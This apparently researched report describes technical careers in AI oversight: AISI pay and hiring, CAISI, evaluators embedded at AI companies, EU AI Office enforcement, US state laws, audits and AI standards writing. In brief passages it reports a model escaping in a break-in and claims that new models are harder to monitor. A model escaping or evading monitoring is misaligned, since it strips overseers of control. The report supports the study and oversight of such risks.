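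AISI needed special arrangements to hire these people. It approached the civil service's recruitment regulator in 2024 because it wanted some of the most sought-after specialists in their fields, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). One result is pay that is unusual for government. AISI splits technical salaries into a civil service base and a "technical talent allowance". Employees can spend both as they like, but the employer's pension contribution of 28.97 per cent applies only to the base. The table below shows the salary levels in the August 2026 advert, with the pension contribution added in the last column.

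| Level | Salary | Base | Allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | about £21,600 |

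Someone hired at level 5 on £110,000 would receive £61,620 as base and £48,380 as allowance. AISI would pay about £17,900 into the pension, bringing the package to almost £128,000. If the whole salary counted towards the pension, the contribution would be about £31,900. Promotion from level 6 to level 7 adds £10,000 to £20,000 a year in allowance but doesn't increase the pension contribution, because the base stays the same.

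These salaries are high for the civil service but low for the industry. Andersson Sundén and colleagues' estimate for senior engineers on the most advanced models starts at $500,000, more than twice the highest of these salaries. Cavanaugh and Camilleri still think AISI has been effective at bringing technical talent into government. Access to the models and to decision-makers is probably part of the reason.

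Applicants for technical posts send a CV and a short written statement, take one or two skills tests, and have two to four interviews, including one with the leadership. The exact steps depend on the post. For a programme manager post it advertised in August, the AI Security Institute (AISI) planned a screening interview, a take-home exercise, a technical interview about that exercise, a behavioural interview and a final half-hour with senior leaders. According to a 2025 AISI research advert, interviewers looked for people who could choose good research problems, write code efficiently, and understand how developers build, train and evaluate frontier models. They also assessed writing, speech and the ability to learn through coaching.

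The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsors visas, whereas applicants for other posts need Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain, EU settled status or another qualifying status. Security vetting can still be an obstacle for people new to Britain. AISI's general guidance is that the lower clearances usually require at least two years of recent residence there and the highest usually requires ten. The programme manager's advert was stricter and listed five years as the normal requirement for a middle-level clearance. Not every post requires vetting, so a researcher moving from abroad should first check whether a post does.

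On 23 November 2026, AISI's careers page listed no open technical posts, though it did list a workplace technology engineer to look after the institute's own systems. AISI may still be hiring researchers, since government teams often recruit in rounds. But even an institute with a large budget and an urgent mission may have no opening when a qualified person is looking for one.

The institute's leadership was also changing. In June 2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ. That month the civil service advertised for a permanent head (*Director AISI*) and a chief research officer (*Chief Research Officer*). At the end of September Jade Leung, who had helped build the institute's research, left her full-time jobs as its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser for personal reasons. She became the institute's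 vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). By late November the careers page described Geoffrey Irving as the former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were by then signing letters as directors.

New leaders may change the research programme, so applicants should find out who will set the priorities of the team they would join. The new leaders will also have to answer to Parliament. In September a House of Commons committee complained, in a letter published by UK Parliament, that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request and had then proposed a date during the recess.

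### The American centre

CAISI does similar work in the US Commerce Department. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, the budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Partnerships like the one with Scale AI are one way for such a small centre to get tests built.

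The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of the centre's parent institute has since served as acting director. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Scale, not the centre, published the chemistry test in October.

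Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. In October, The Information had reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said the move was necessary because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

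Critics fear that political staff could alter or bury findings that embarrass the administration or the technology industry. Supporters reply that a centre close to the president will have more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point about influence, since an excellent report is useless if nobody with authority reads it. AISI has benefited from similar closeness. It is part of a government department, and its chief technology officer was also the prime minister's adviser until September.

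Publication is the more important difference between AISI and CAISSI. AISI disclosed its own failed test within a week, and Downing Street published the directors' letter the day after it was dated. CAISSI's critics have produced no public evidence that anyone changed a finding, but outsiders cannot check findings it doesn't publish. This also affects recruitment, because scientists who hope to return to a university need published work and can no longer count on being able to publish at CAISSI.

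### Evaluators inside the companies

Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside AI companies to check how the companies manage risks. Two companies had already begun to try this. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place in banks. The comparison is generous, because METR's staff are there by invitation and lack the legal authority that bank examiners have.

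OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company has agreements with METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each organization has a defined task instead of general access.

The value of these jobs depends heavily on what evaluators are allowed to publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and it gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, though the company can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Companies have secrets worth protecting, including details that would help an attacker. But Byrne told Burnham at the November hearing that Anthropic had recently redacted "a lot of the evidence"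 in an evaluator's work on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. He did not name the evaluator, but redactions on that scale are hard to describe as narrow. Evaluators could make such disputes easier to judge by publishing how many redactions were made and why. Laws that require outside audits may eventually settle some of these terms.

An embedded evaluator also relies on employees willing to explain what the documents leave out. On 9 October OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" and of breaking its rules on sensitive information, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The three deny this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated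 with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can have a duty to speak to an evaluator and still share something outside the agreed limits, and an outsider cannot tell whether that happened here without seeing the messages. The three researchers warned that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, METR and the other assessors will learn less from OpenAI's staff, however freely the assessors can publish. Anyone joining an AI company or its outside evaluator should get a written answer, before starting, on what employees may tell evaluators and through which channels.

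## Enforcing AI laws from inside a regulator

Britain's AISI can test a model only if the developer agrees, but since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to compel developers to provide documents about any general-purpose AI model on the European market, and access to the model itself. The European Commission, of which the Office is part, can order changes, restrict sales or fine the developer, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026).

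Technical officers handle these cases in teams with lawyers and policy staff. The fullest description of their work is the European Commission's July recruitment call, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), which sought people to test models, investigate infringements, follow the market and deal with companies. One case can involve all of these tasks.

### Spotting a possible breach

A case may start with a tip. The Office has opened separate channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, and for companies that build products on someone else's model. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports the Office, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The panel can send the Office a formal warning about a model, known as a qualified alert. The officer's first job is to work out which tips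 describe something the model could have done.

Officers also have to look for problems themselves. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to a Chinese news report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

Part of this monitoring is arithmetic. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of such models have extra duties. Suppose a provider declares 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the officer learns that it rented 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second each, those chips could have performed slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This doesn't prove that the provider lied, since some of the chips may have been idle or doing other work, but the officer can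 ask how the provider used them.

### Asking for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Each was titled "Simple request for information". Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, found that title misleading in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55, which obliges them to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

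Engineers can make the questions hard to evade. A provider can answer "How do you test for hacking ability?" with general remarks. It is much harder to be vague if the Office asks which version of the model the provider tested, how many times, with which tools, with the safety filters on or off, and how often the model succeeded.

In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), which summarises a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A lawyer could draft most of these questions, but an engineer has to judge whether the changes would have prevented the incidents.

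The Hugging Face case also shows how a legal question can depend on a technical one. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear how the Act could be enforced over the break-in, according to a New York Times analysis summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). But one of the two models was OpenAI's flagship, Sol, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Somebody therefore has to establish how the version that escaped differed from any version already on sale in Europe.

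### Reading the safety documents

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to meet the Act's requirements. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk give the Office a report on each model and a framework that sets out how they manage risk in general.

An officer can start by comparing the framework with the model report. If the framework commits the company to stronger security once a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, and the report shows that the model can, the stronger security should be in place. The officer then looks at the evidence behind each claim, such as how many attempts a reassuring result on a hacking test is based on.

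Meta is the most prominent provider that has not signed the code. According to Christoph, the Commission warns in its guidelines that companies that have not signed should expect to receive more requests for information and to supply more detail. Not signing therefore creates more work for the Office's technical staff as well as for the companies.

The company's documents are weak evidence if nobody can check them. In November three nonprofits, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on the providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results. The tools for verifying such claims are still immature, as the experiments with power probes showed.

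### Demanding access and testing the model

If the documents leave doubts, or the expert panel sends an alert, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before demanding access to the model, including its source code, through the provider's programming interface or other technical means. Fortune (2026) adds that officials can interview a company's staff.

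Before a regulator's lawyers can demand access to a model, an engineer has to specify what access they need. If the lawyers ask only for "the model", the company might provide just the public version, with all its filters on.

The testing resembles AISI's, except that the team may have to convince a court of the result. A researcher can publish a surprising result and let others try to repeat it, but an officer in a case team has to be able to repeat it for the provider's own experts, perhaps two years later, after the provider has retired the model. The team therefore needs to keep the exact version number, the settings, every transcript and a record of who handled them. Paralegals in the Office manage the case files, but they rely on the engineer to record the settings.

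### Proving an infringement

Lawyers decide which duty the provider may have broken, and engineers help them show that it did. For example, Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, so an engineer has to say what a competent team would have done at the time. It would be unfair to judge the provider against a better method published six months later.

The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently. Suppose a provider writes in its model report that the model can't break into a company network, but an internal log from two weeks earlier records 6 successful break-ins in 20 attempts. An engineer can tell whether the log covers the same model and a comparable test. If it does, the lawyers have evidence that the provider knew, or should have known, that the report was wrong.

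Before it imposes a fine, the Commission has to share its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. The provider can later challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. A technical officer can therefore expect to spend a lot of time answering objections from people who understand the model better than anyone in the Office.

### Ordering changes or a fine

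The Commission can require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also accept a provider's promises and make them legally binding, which is usually quicker. Engineers judge whether a remedy would work and how to check it. For example, a provider can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, but if it has released the weights, a recall won't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

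Under Article 101 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, a provider that ignores a request for information or refuses access faces the same maximum fine as for other failures, 3 per cent of turnover. Christoph, however, gives a lower maximum for obstruction, 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million. A lower limit would have been a serious weakness, because a provider might have found it cheaper to withhold a damaging document than to hand it over.

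Cases like these can take years. The nearest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers but fined nobody in the first year. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case. In the AI Office, a newly hired contract officer would need their contract renewed at least once to work on a case of that length from start to finish.

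### The 2027 posts

The July call covered about 40 contract posts over 2027 for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, with no breakdown by role. All the posts depend on the EU's budget for 2027 and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment.

The call divided technology specialists into ten sub-profiles. The right-hand column below suggests where each would be most useful in a case.

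| Sub-profile | Expertise the Commission asked for | Likely use in a case |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Large-scale training, language models, agents | Working out how a provider built its model |
| Software engineering | Complex AI systems, or general software with an interest in AI | Building test tools |
| Sociotechnical research | Experiments and surveys on risks to society | Measuring effects on users |
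| Security | Protecting weights, auditing, offensive hacking | Investigating thefts and break-ins |
| Safety | Evaluations, jailbreaking, interpretability, monitoring | Testing models and safeguards |
| Technical project management | Coordinating mixed teams | Keeping a case on schedule |
| Audit and compliance | Comparing AI systems with legal requirements | Finding gaps in documents |
| Risk areas | Loss of control, weapons, cyber, manipulation | Judging how serious a result is |
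| Infrastructure | AI chips, data centres, supply chains | Checking declared compute |
| Foresight and quantitative analysis | Forecasting, economics, game theory | Choosing which models to watch |

Candidates could also offer a mix of these skills. The call named no degree subject for technologists, but the 2024 round required a master's degree in a relevant field and at least a year of technical experience. It counted regulatory experience as an advantage but did not require it. Legal officers needed a law degree and, depending on the degree, at least two or three years of relevant practice.

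All applicants had to be EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second. The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six. The work is in Brussels, and rules on conflicts of interest apply.

The deadline for the call was 8 September, but the general database for EU contract staff accepts registrations all year. When a post becomes vacant, managers search the list of people who expressed interest and may invite the best matches to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Passing the test doesn't guarantee an offer. Anyone hoping to apply in a later round can save time by registering before it opens.

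### The pay

The call gave no salaries. The best available guide is a set of examples for the 2024 round from artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Someone with two years' experience who moved to Brussels with a partner and no children would take home about €4,180 a month. With more than five years' experience, they would take home €4,670 a month, or about €56,000 a year. The same person with two children under six would take home €6,170 a month.

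The extra years of experience therefore added €490 a month, much less than the €1,500 in family allowances for the two children. Pay has probably risen since 2024, but an experienced engineer without children still earns relatively little extra for that experience.

Transformer's 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the office's advertised salaries at $55,000 to $120,000, with very little tax to pay. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, considered this good pay in almost any other sector but uncompetitive in AI.

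The six-year limit is a disadvantage for the Office as well as the employee. The Commission recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. If they have the same kind of contract, those who stay will start to reach the limit in 2030, when they will be among the few people in Europe with six years' experience supervising these models. AI companies and their law firms will be eager to hire them.

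### How many people enforce the Act

Published counts of the AI Office's staff differ mainly because they cover different groups. The Office as a whole had more than 140 staff in 2026, according to a reply to the European Parliament by Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Many of them do no enforcement work. In 2025 the Office's six units included ones for robotics, health and "AI for societal good", according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*.

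Two units do most of the enforcement, one for regulation and compliance and one for AI safety. Politis reported that they had 71 staff between them when the new powers took effect. Virkkunen replied that the safety unit had more than 40, mostly with technical backgrounds, while Stan gave 36 in late July and the New York Times about 40 in September. Hiring and departures could easily explain the difference. These counts leave roughly 31 to 35 of the 71 in the compliance unit.

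The Office took a long time to reach this size. In May 2024 the Commission announced that the Office would have more than 140 staff when it started work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). In an article for European Business Review that December, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted only about 85, of whom about 30 worked on the Act. By autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year. Virkkunen's figure suggests it didn't reach the resulting total of 160.

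Coincidentally, campaigners also want 160 staff. In September, the Czech site AI Founders attributed the demand for 160 by 2030 to an open letter from eight think tanks and dozens of experts, in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). In May, Christoph had already credited the number to a report by Pour Demain. According to Christoph, the report recommended at least 160 people just to supervise general-purpose models, so comparing the target with the Office's total of 140 makes the gap look far too small.

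The 71 people in the two enforcing units are a closer comparison, though some of them work on other parts of the Act. Going from 71 to 160 by 2030 would mean adding about 22 people a year. Filling all 40 posts in 2027 would bring the total to about 111 if nobody left, which is ahead of that pace. Fortune also reports 38 additional staff, and MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports 53, but adding these figures to the 40 would probably count some posts twice.

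The Office has too few staff to examine every provider closely. AI Founders expects it to act mainly on complaints for now. Voss, who has called for at least 200 people in the two units, said in autumn 2026 that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. But the Office did send its first requests within about three weeks of gaining the power to do so.

### Why hiring was slow, and what has changed

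Pay was only one of the obstacles to recruitment in 2025. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that hiring took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Only EU citizens could apply, and officials felt pressure to balance nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought this was an unwritten political wish more than a formal rule. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said there were few European AI specialists, and that many of them preferred the United States, London or Paris to Brussels.

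AISI could pay more than the AI Office and hire almost any nationality, and it grew much faster. At least two people left the Office for AISI in 2025. But the Office attracted some strong candidates, including a former AISI researcher, a Google employee, and Jan Brauner, who came from Oxford and RAND and was the first staff member of the Office's safety unit.

Some of the gaps have since closed. In summer 2026 the Office appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Applications for the post had closed about a year and a half earlier, in December 2024. The expert panel has also met, so staff can call on outside specialists.

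An officer hired in 2027 can demand answers instead of only preparing for enforcement, as one hired in 2025 did. This may attract people who would otherwise choose a testing institute, but the July call kept the citizenship rule, the language requirements, the short contracts and the Brussels location. Someone who applied in September 2026 could wait more than a year for a post that depends on a budget decision.

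### Regulators in the member states

The AI Office enforces only part of the Act. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, clarified which AI products the Office supervises. They include products whose maker also built the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other AI products, such as a small company's software for sorting job applications.

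The Act requires these authorities to have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety. This should create technical posts in all 27 member states, but governments have been slow. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission which office would serve as their single point of contact, according to 高.

The same amending law gave governments a reason to delay hiring. It postponed the rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as recruitment software, to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*. A government that hires in 2026 pays inspectors who can't yet enforce those rules, but if it waits until late 2027, it will be competing for the same people with other governments that waited.

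Ireland shows how a small country can share its experts. In September 2025 the government named 15 existing bodies as AI authorities, including the Central Bank, the Data Protection Commission and the regulator for medicines and medical devices. It also planned a national AI office, due by August 2026, to coordinate them and give them shared access to technical expertise. A central team serving 15 bodies could keep a machine learning engineer busy, which a medicines regulator with three difficult AI cases a year couldn't do alone.

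The central office needs engineers who can move from a diagnostic tool one month to a credit-scoring model the next. The medicines regulator has more use for a statistician who knows clinical trials and can learn enough about AI to see that a company tested its tool on the wrong patients. For the job at the medicines regulator, experience in the regulated industry is probably worth more than experience training large models.

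### Posts in the American states

State laws on the most advanced models give officials less to do. New York's law, like SB 53, leaves companies to write their own safety frameworks. Only a few companies are large enough to face the strictest duties, so a small team could read all of their frameworks.

California divides the work among existing agencies. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, usually within 15 days, and the attorney general can sue. Starting by January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. This task is small but highly technical, and it could cover the 10²⁶ threshold that Anthropic's disclosure called into question.

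New York has given this work to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers. The state's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and registration has opened for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers. Those developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

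New York's officials will see some incidents earlier than California's but with fewer facts, because after 72 hours a company may still not know how a model escaped. They will need someone who can judge from an incomplete report whether other companies are in danger. People who have handled cyberattacks already do this, and the department has long regulated banks' cybersecurity. Security engineers may find it easier to move into these jobs than researchers who have only tested models.

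### How audits move the jobs

Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring large developers to commission an independent audit every year from 2028. It was the first state to do so (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Under a law like this, most of the new technical jobs will be in audit firms, because developers pay for the detailed inspection and the state needs fewer engineers of its own.

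The federal government is encouraging the same shift without a law. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may sign their contracts before anyone knows the minimum they should check for.

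The six companies made these commitments voluntarily, so the jobs could disappear if the companies or the White House lose interest. The Illinois audits are a safer basis for a career because the law requires one every year. But Congress could override such state laws, so auditors with customers in several jurisdictions will be better protected.

In Europe, signatories to the Code of Practice must let qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if they searched early enough and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception makes a shortage of evaluators a legal problem as well as a commercial one, because it lets providers comply without an outside evaluation.

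Private auditors can pay more than a regulator and hire people of any nationality. But the companies they examine pay their fees, control their access and decide whether to renew their contracts. Accountants have had the same conflict of interest for more than a century. Governments responded to the worst accounting scandals by creating public bodies to inspect the auditors, but AI auditing has no established equivalent.

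A regulator that relies on audits still needs engineers, though fewer of them and usually more senior ones. When an auditor reports that a model's safeguards held, a former evaluator would ask how hard the auditor had tried to break them, a question that an official who has never tested a model could easily miss. Illinois has until 2028 to hire such engineers, and by then it will be competing with audit firms for them.

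## Writing technical standards for AI

Auditors of AI companies need to know what counts as adequate testing, but the law rarely defines it. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to have testing procedures, but it doesn't specify a method or a pass mark. People who write technical standards supply that detail. The first standard for the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management and took almost three and a half years to go from the European Commission's request to legal effect.

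Writing standards has unusual power for work that private organisations do largely with unpaid experts. Once the European Commission cites a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, anyone who follows the standard is presumed to meet the law. Companies can choose another method, but must then produce their own evidence that it satisfies the law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law.

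### From request to legal effect

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, for standards to support the AI Act, which was still a draft. They gave the job to JTC 21, the joint AI committee they had set up in 2021. Before a group can draft a standard, the standards organisations have to approve a new work item, which fixes the standard's subject and scope. According to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, that approval came in October 2024.

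A working group then wrote the text. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that about a dozen officials had reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts for the AI Act in February 2025. The officials found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

The public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. During an enquiry, each national standards body collects comments from its own country, sends them to the committee and votes on the draft. Seventeen partner organisations, including the European Trade Union Confederation, could also comment. The most useful comments name a clause, explain what is wrong with it and offer new wording, which a working group can adopt much faster than it can act on a complaint.

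The formal vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The standards organisations adopted the text on 12 July, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of that month. The Commission's citation of the standard took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

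EN 18286 is now in force, but the presumption of conformity covers only Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. A company that follows the standard has to show separately that its product is accurate and secure and keeps proper records. The standard on record-keeping, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), was still a draft in July.

### Turning a duty into a clause

Article 17 calls for "examination, test and validation procedures" before, during and after development. A company could claim to comply after trying its software on a few cases. The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), made that harder by requiring written test plans that suit the product's purpose and foreseeable misuse. The plans had to include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting a result, and describe the test conditions in enough detail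 for someone else to repeat the test. The final wording may differ.

Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications, and its test plan allows the software to reject no more than 5 per cent of suitable applicants. In a test of 400 suitable applicants, the software rejects 16, or 4 per cent. With so few applicants, the margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points, so the true rate could be almost 6 per cent, which is over the limit. If the software rejects 80 out of 2,000, the rate is still 4 per cent, but the margin shrinks to about 0.9 points and the whole range is below the limit. A good test plan therefore specifies the number of applicants, who decides which of them are suitable, and whether the whole range has to be under 5 per cent, so that an auditor can check each requirement.

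The draft let the company choose the 5 per cent limit. One standard has to cover exam marking, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery, so a single figure for all of them would make no sense. But this also lets a company set itself an easy limit. Companion standards on risk management and accuracy are meant to make that harder. Until they are ready, an auditor will find it easier to spot a missing limit than to challenge a lax one.

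The committee could not simply reuse ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. The Commission rejected it for this purpose because its aim and concept of risk were different. In international management standards, risk usually means uncertainty about whether an organisation will meet its objectives. The European draft defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, including harm to people's health and rights. A company could manage risks to its objectives well while its software treated applicants unfairly. Much of a standards writer's skill is noticing such differences between documents that look almost the same.

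### Why the standards were late

| Step | Original date | Actual or current date |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of the requested standards | April 2025 | July 2026 for EN 18286 |
| Start of the EN 18286 enquiry | 10 September 2025 | 30 October 2025 |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

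The work item for EN 18286 was approved 17 months after the request, leaving only six months before the April 2025 deadline given in a Council of the EU timeline. Much of the delay therefore came before drafting could formally start. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research body, found that agreeing on new work items and their scope had strained the standards committees' decision-making. adamleonsmith gives two more reasons: JTC 21 had to find consensus among an unusually large and varied membership, and the Commission had asked for standards in areas with no established good practice.

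Under the original plan, companies would have had 16 months to apply the standards before the first high-risk rules took effect. The Commission later moved the deadline for the standards to August 2026, the same month as the rules, which left companies no time. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed on a package of measures to speed up the work, which *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called exceptional. According to the law firm CMS, the measures cut the number of stages and gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. CMS also reported that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus.

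A month later the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start once standards or other support were ready, or on a final date if they were not. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which they set in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The late standards were a central reason for the postponement. The same law also reduced paperwork for smaller companies.

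EN 18286 was then published earlier than January 2027, the date CEN-CENELEC had forecast in late 2025. Companies have almost 14 months between its citation and the start of the first high-risk rules, but will have less time for any companion standard that is still unfinished.

### Joining a committee

Most people reach JTC 21 through their national standards body, such as BSI in Britain or DIN in Germany. The body runs a mirror committee that follows the European work and decides the country's position, and it can nominate members to the European working groups. The same route usually leads to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee behind ISO/IEC 42001. In Luxembourg, for example, one national committee gives its members access to both, according to ILNAS's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

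| Body | How to take part | Who votes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| National mirror committee | Apply to the national standards body | Members help to settle the country's position | Free in some countries; an annual fee in others |
| JTC 21 | Nomination by a national body, or work for a partner organisation | National bodies | Time and travel |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | Nomination by a national body | National bodies, one vote per participating country | Time and travel |
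| NIST (United States) | Comment on drafts, or work there | No public vote | Free to comment |

BSI does not charge its committee members, but DIN charges most companies to take part. Even reading a draft can cost money. DIN (2026) sold the draft of EN 18286 for €149.80 or more, although the Greek standards body had the text on its consultation website. An American who wants a say in SC 42's work usually has to join the US mirror committee, whose member organisations pay annual fees.

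Time is usually the largest burden. More than 300 experts from 24 countries attended a four-day JTC 21 meeting in Stavanger in May 2025, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*, and most of the work takes place between such meetings. An expert who gave half a day a week to EN 18286 between its approval as a work item and the public enquiry would have spent about 26 working days on it. A freelance consultant who charges €800 a day would lose more than €20,000 of income in that time. That is a small sum for a large company, which gains influence over a rule it will have to follow.

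### Who gets paid

Standards committees pay almost none of their experts. Most are paid by an employer that wants to influence the standard or learn its contents early, usually a technology company, consultancy, university or public authority. So for most people, standards work is part of another job. Full-time posts are mainly in organisations that manage the process, review the standards or represent a particular group.

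One such post is in a committee's secretariat, which Danish Standards provides for JTC 21. The secretary organises meetings, circulates drafts and tracks votes and comments. The job suits someone who can follow a technical argument without joining in, because a secretary has to stay neutral even when their own country has a strong view.

The Commission also employs people to follow the standards work. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it listed seven officials as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office's compliance unit. They attend meetings, explain the law and review drafts, but they don't write the standards or vote. When a standard is finished, reviewers check whether its requirements are clear enough to prevent arbitrary choices and whether its tests are reproducible. Someone with the audit and compliance profile in the AI Office's July recruitment call would fit this work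 well, though the same citizenship and language rules apply.

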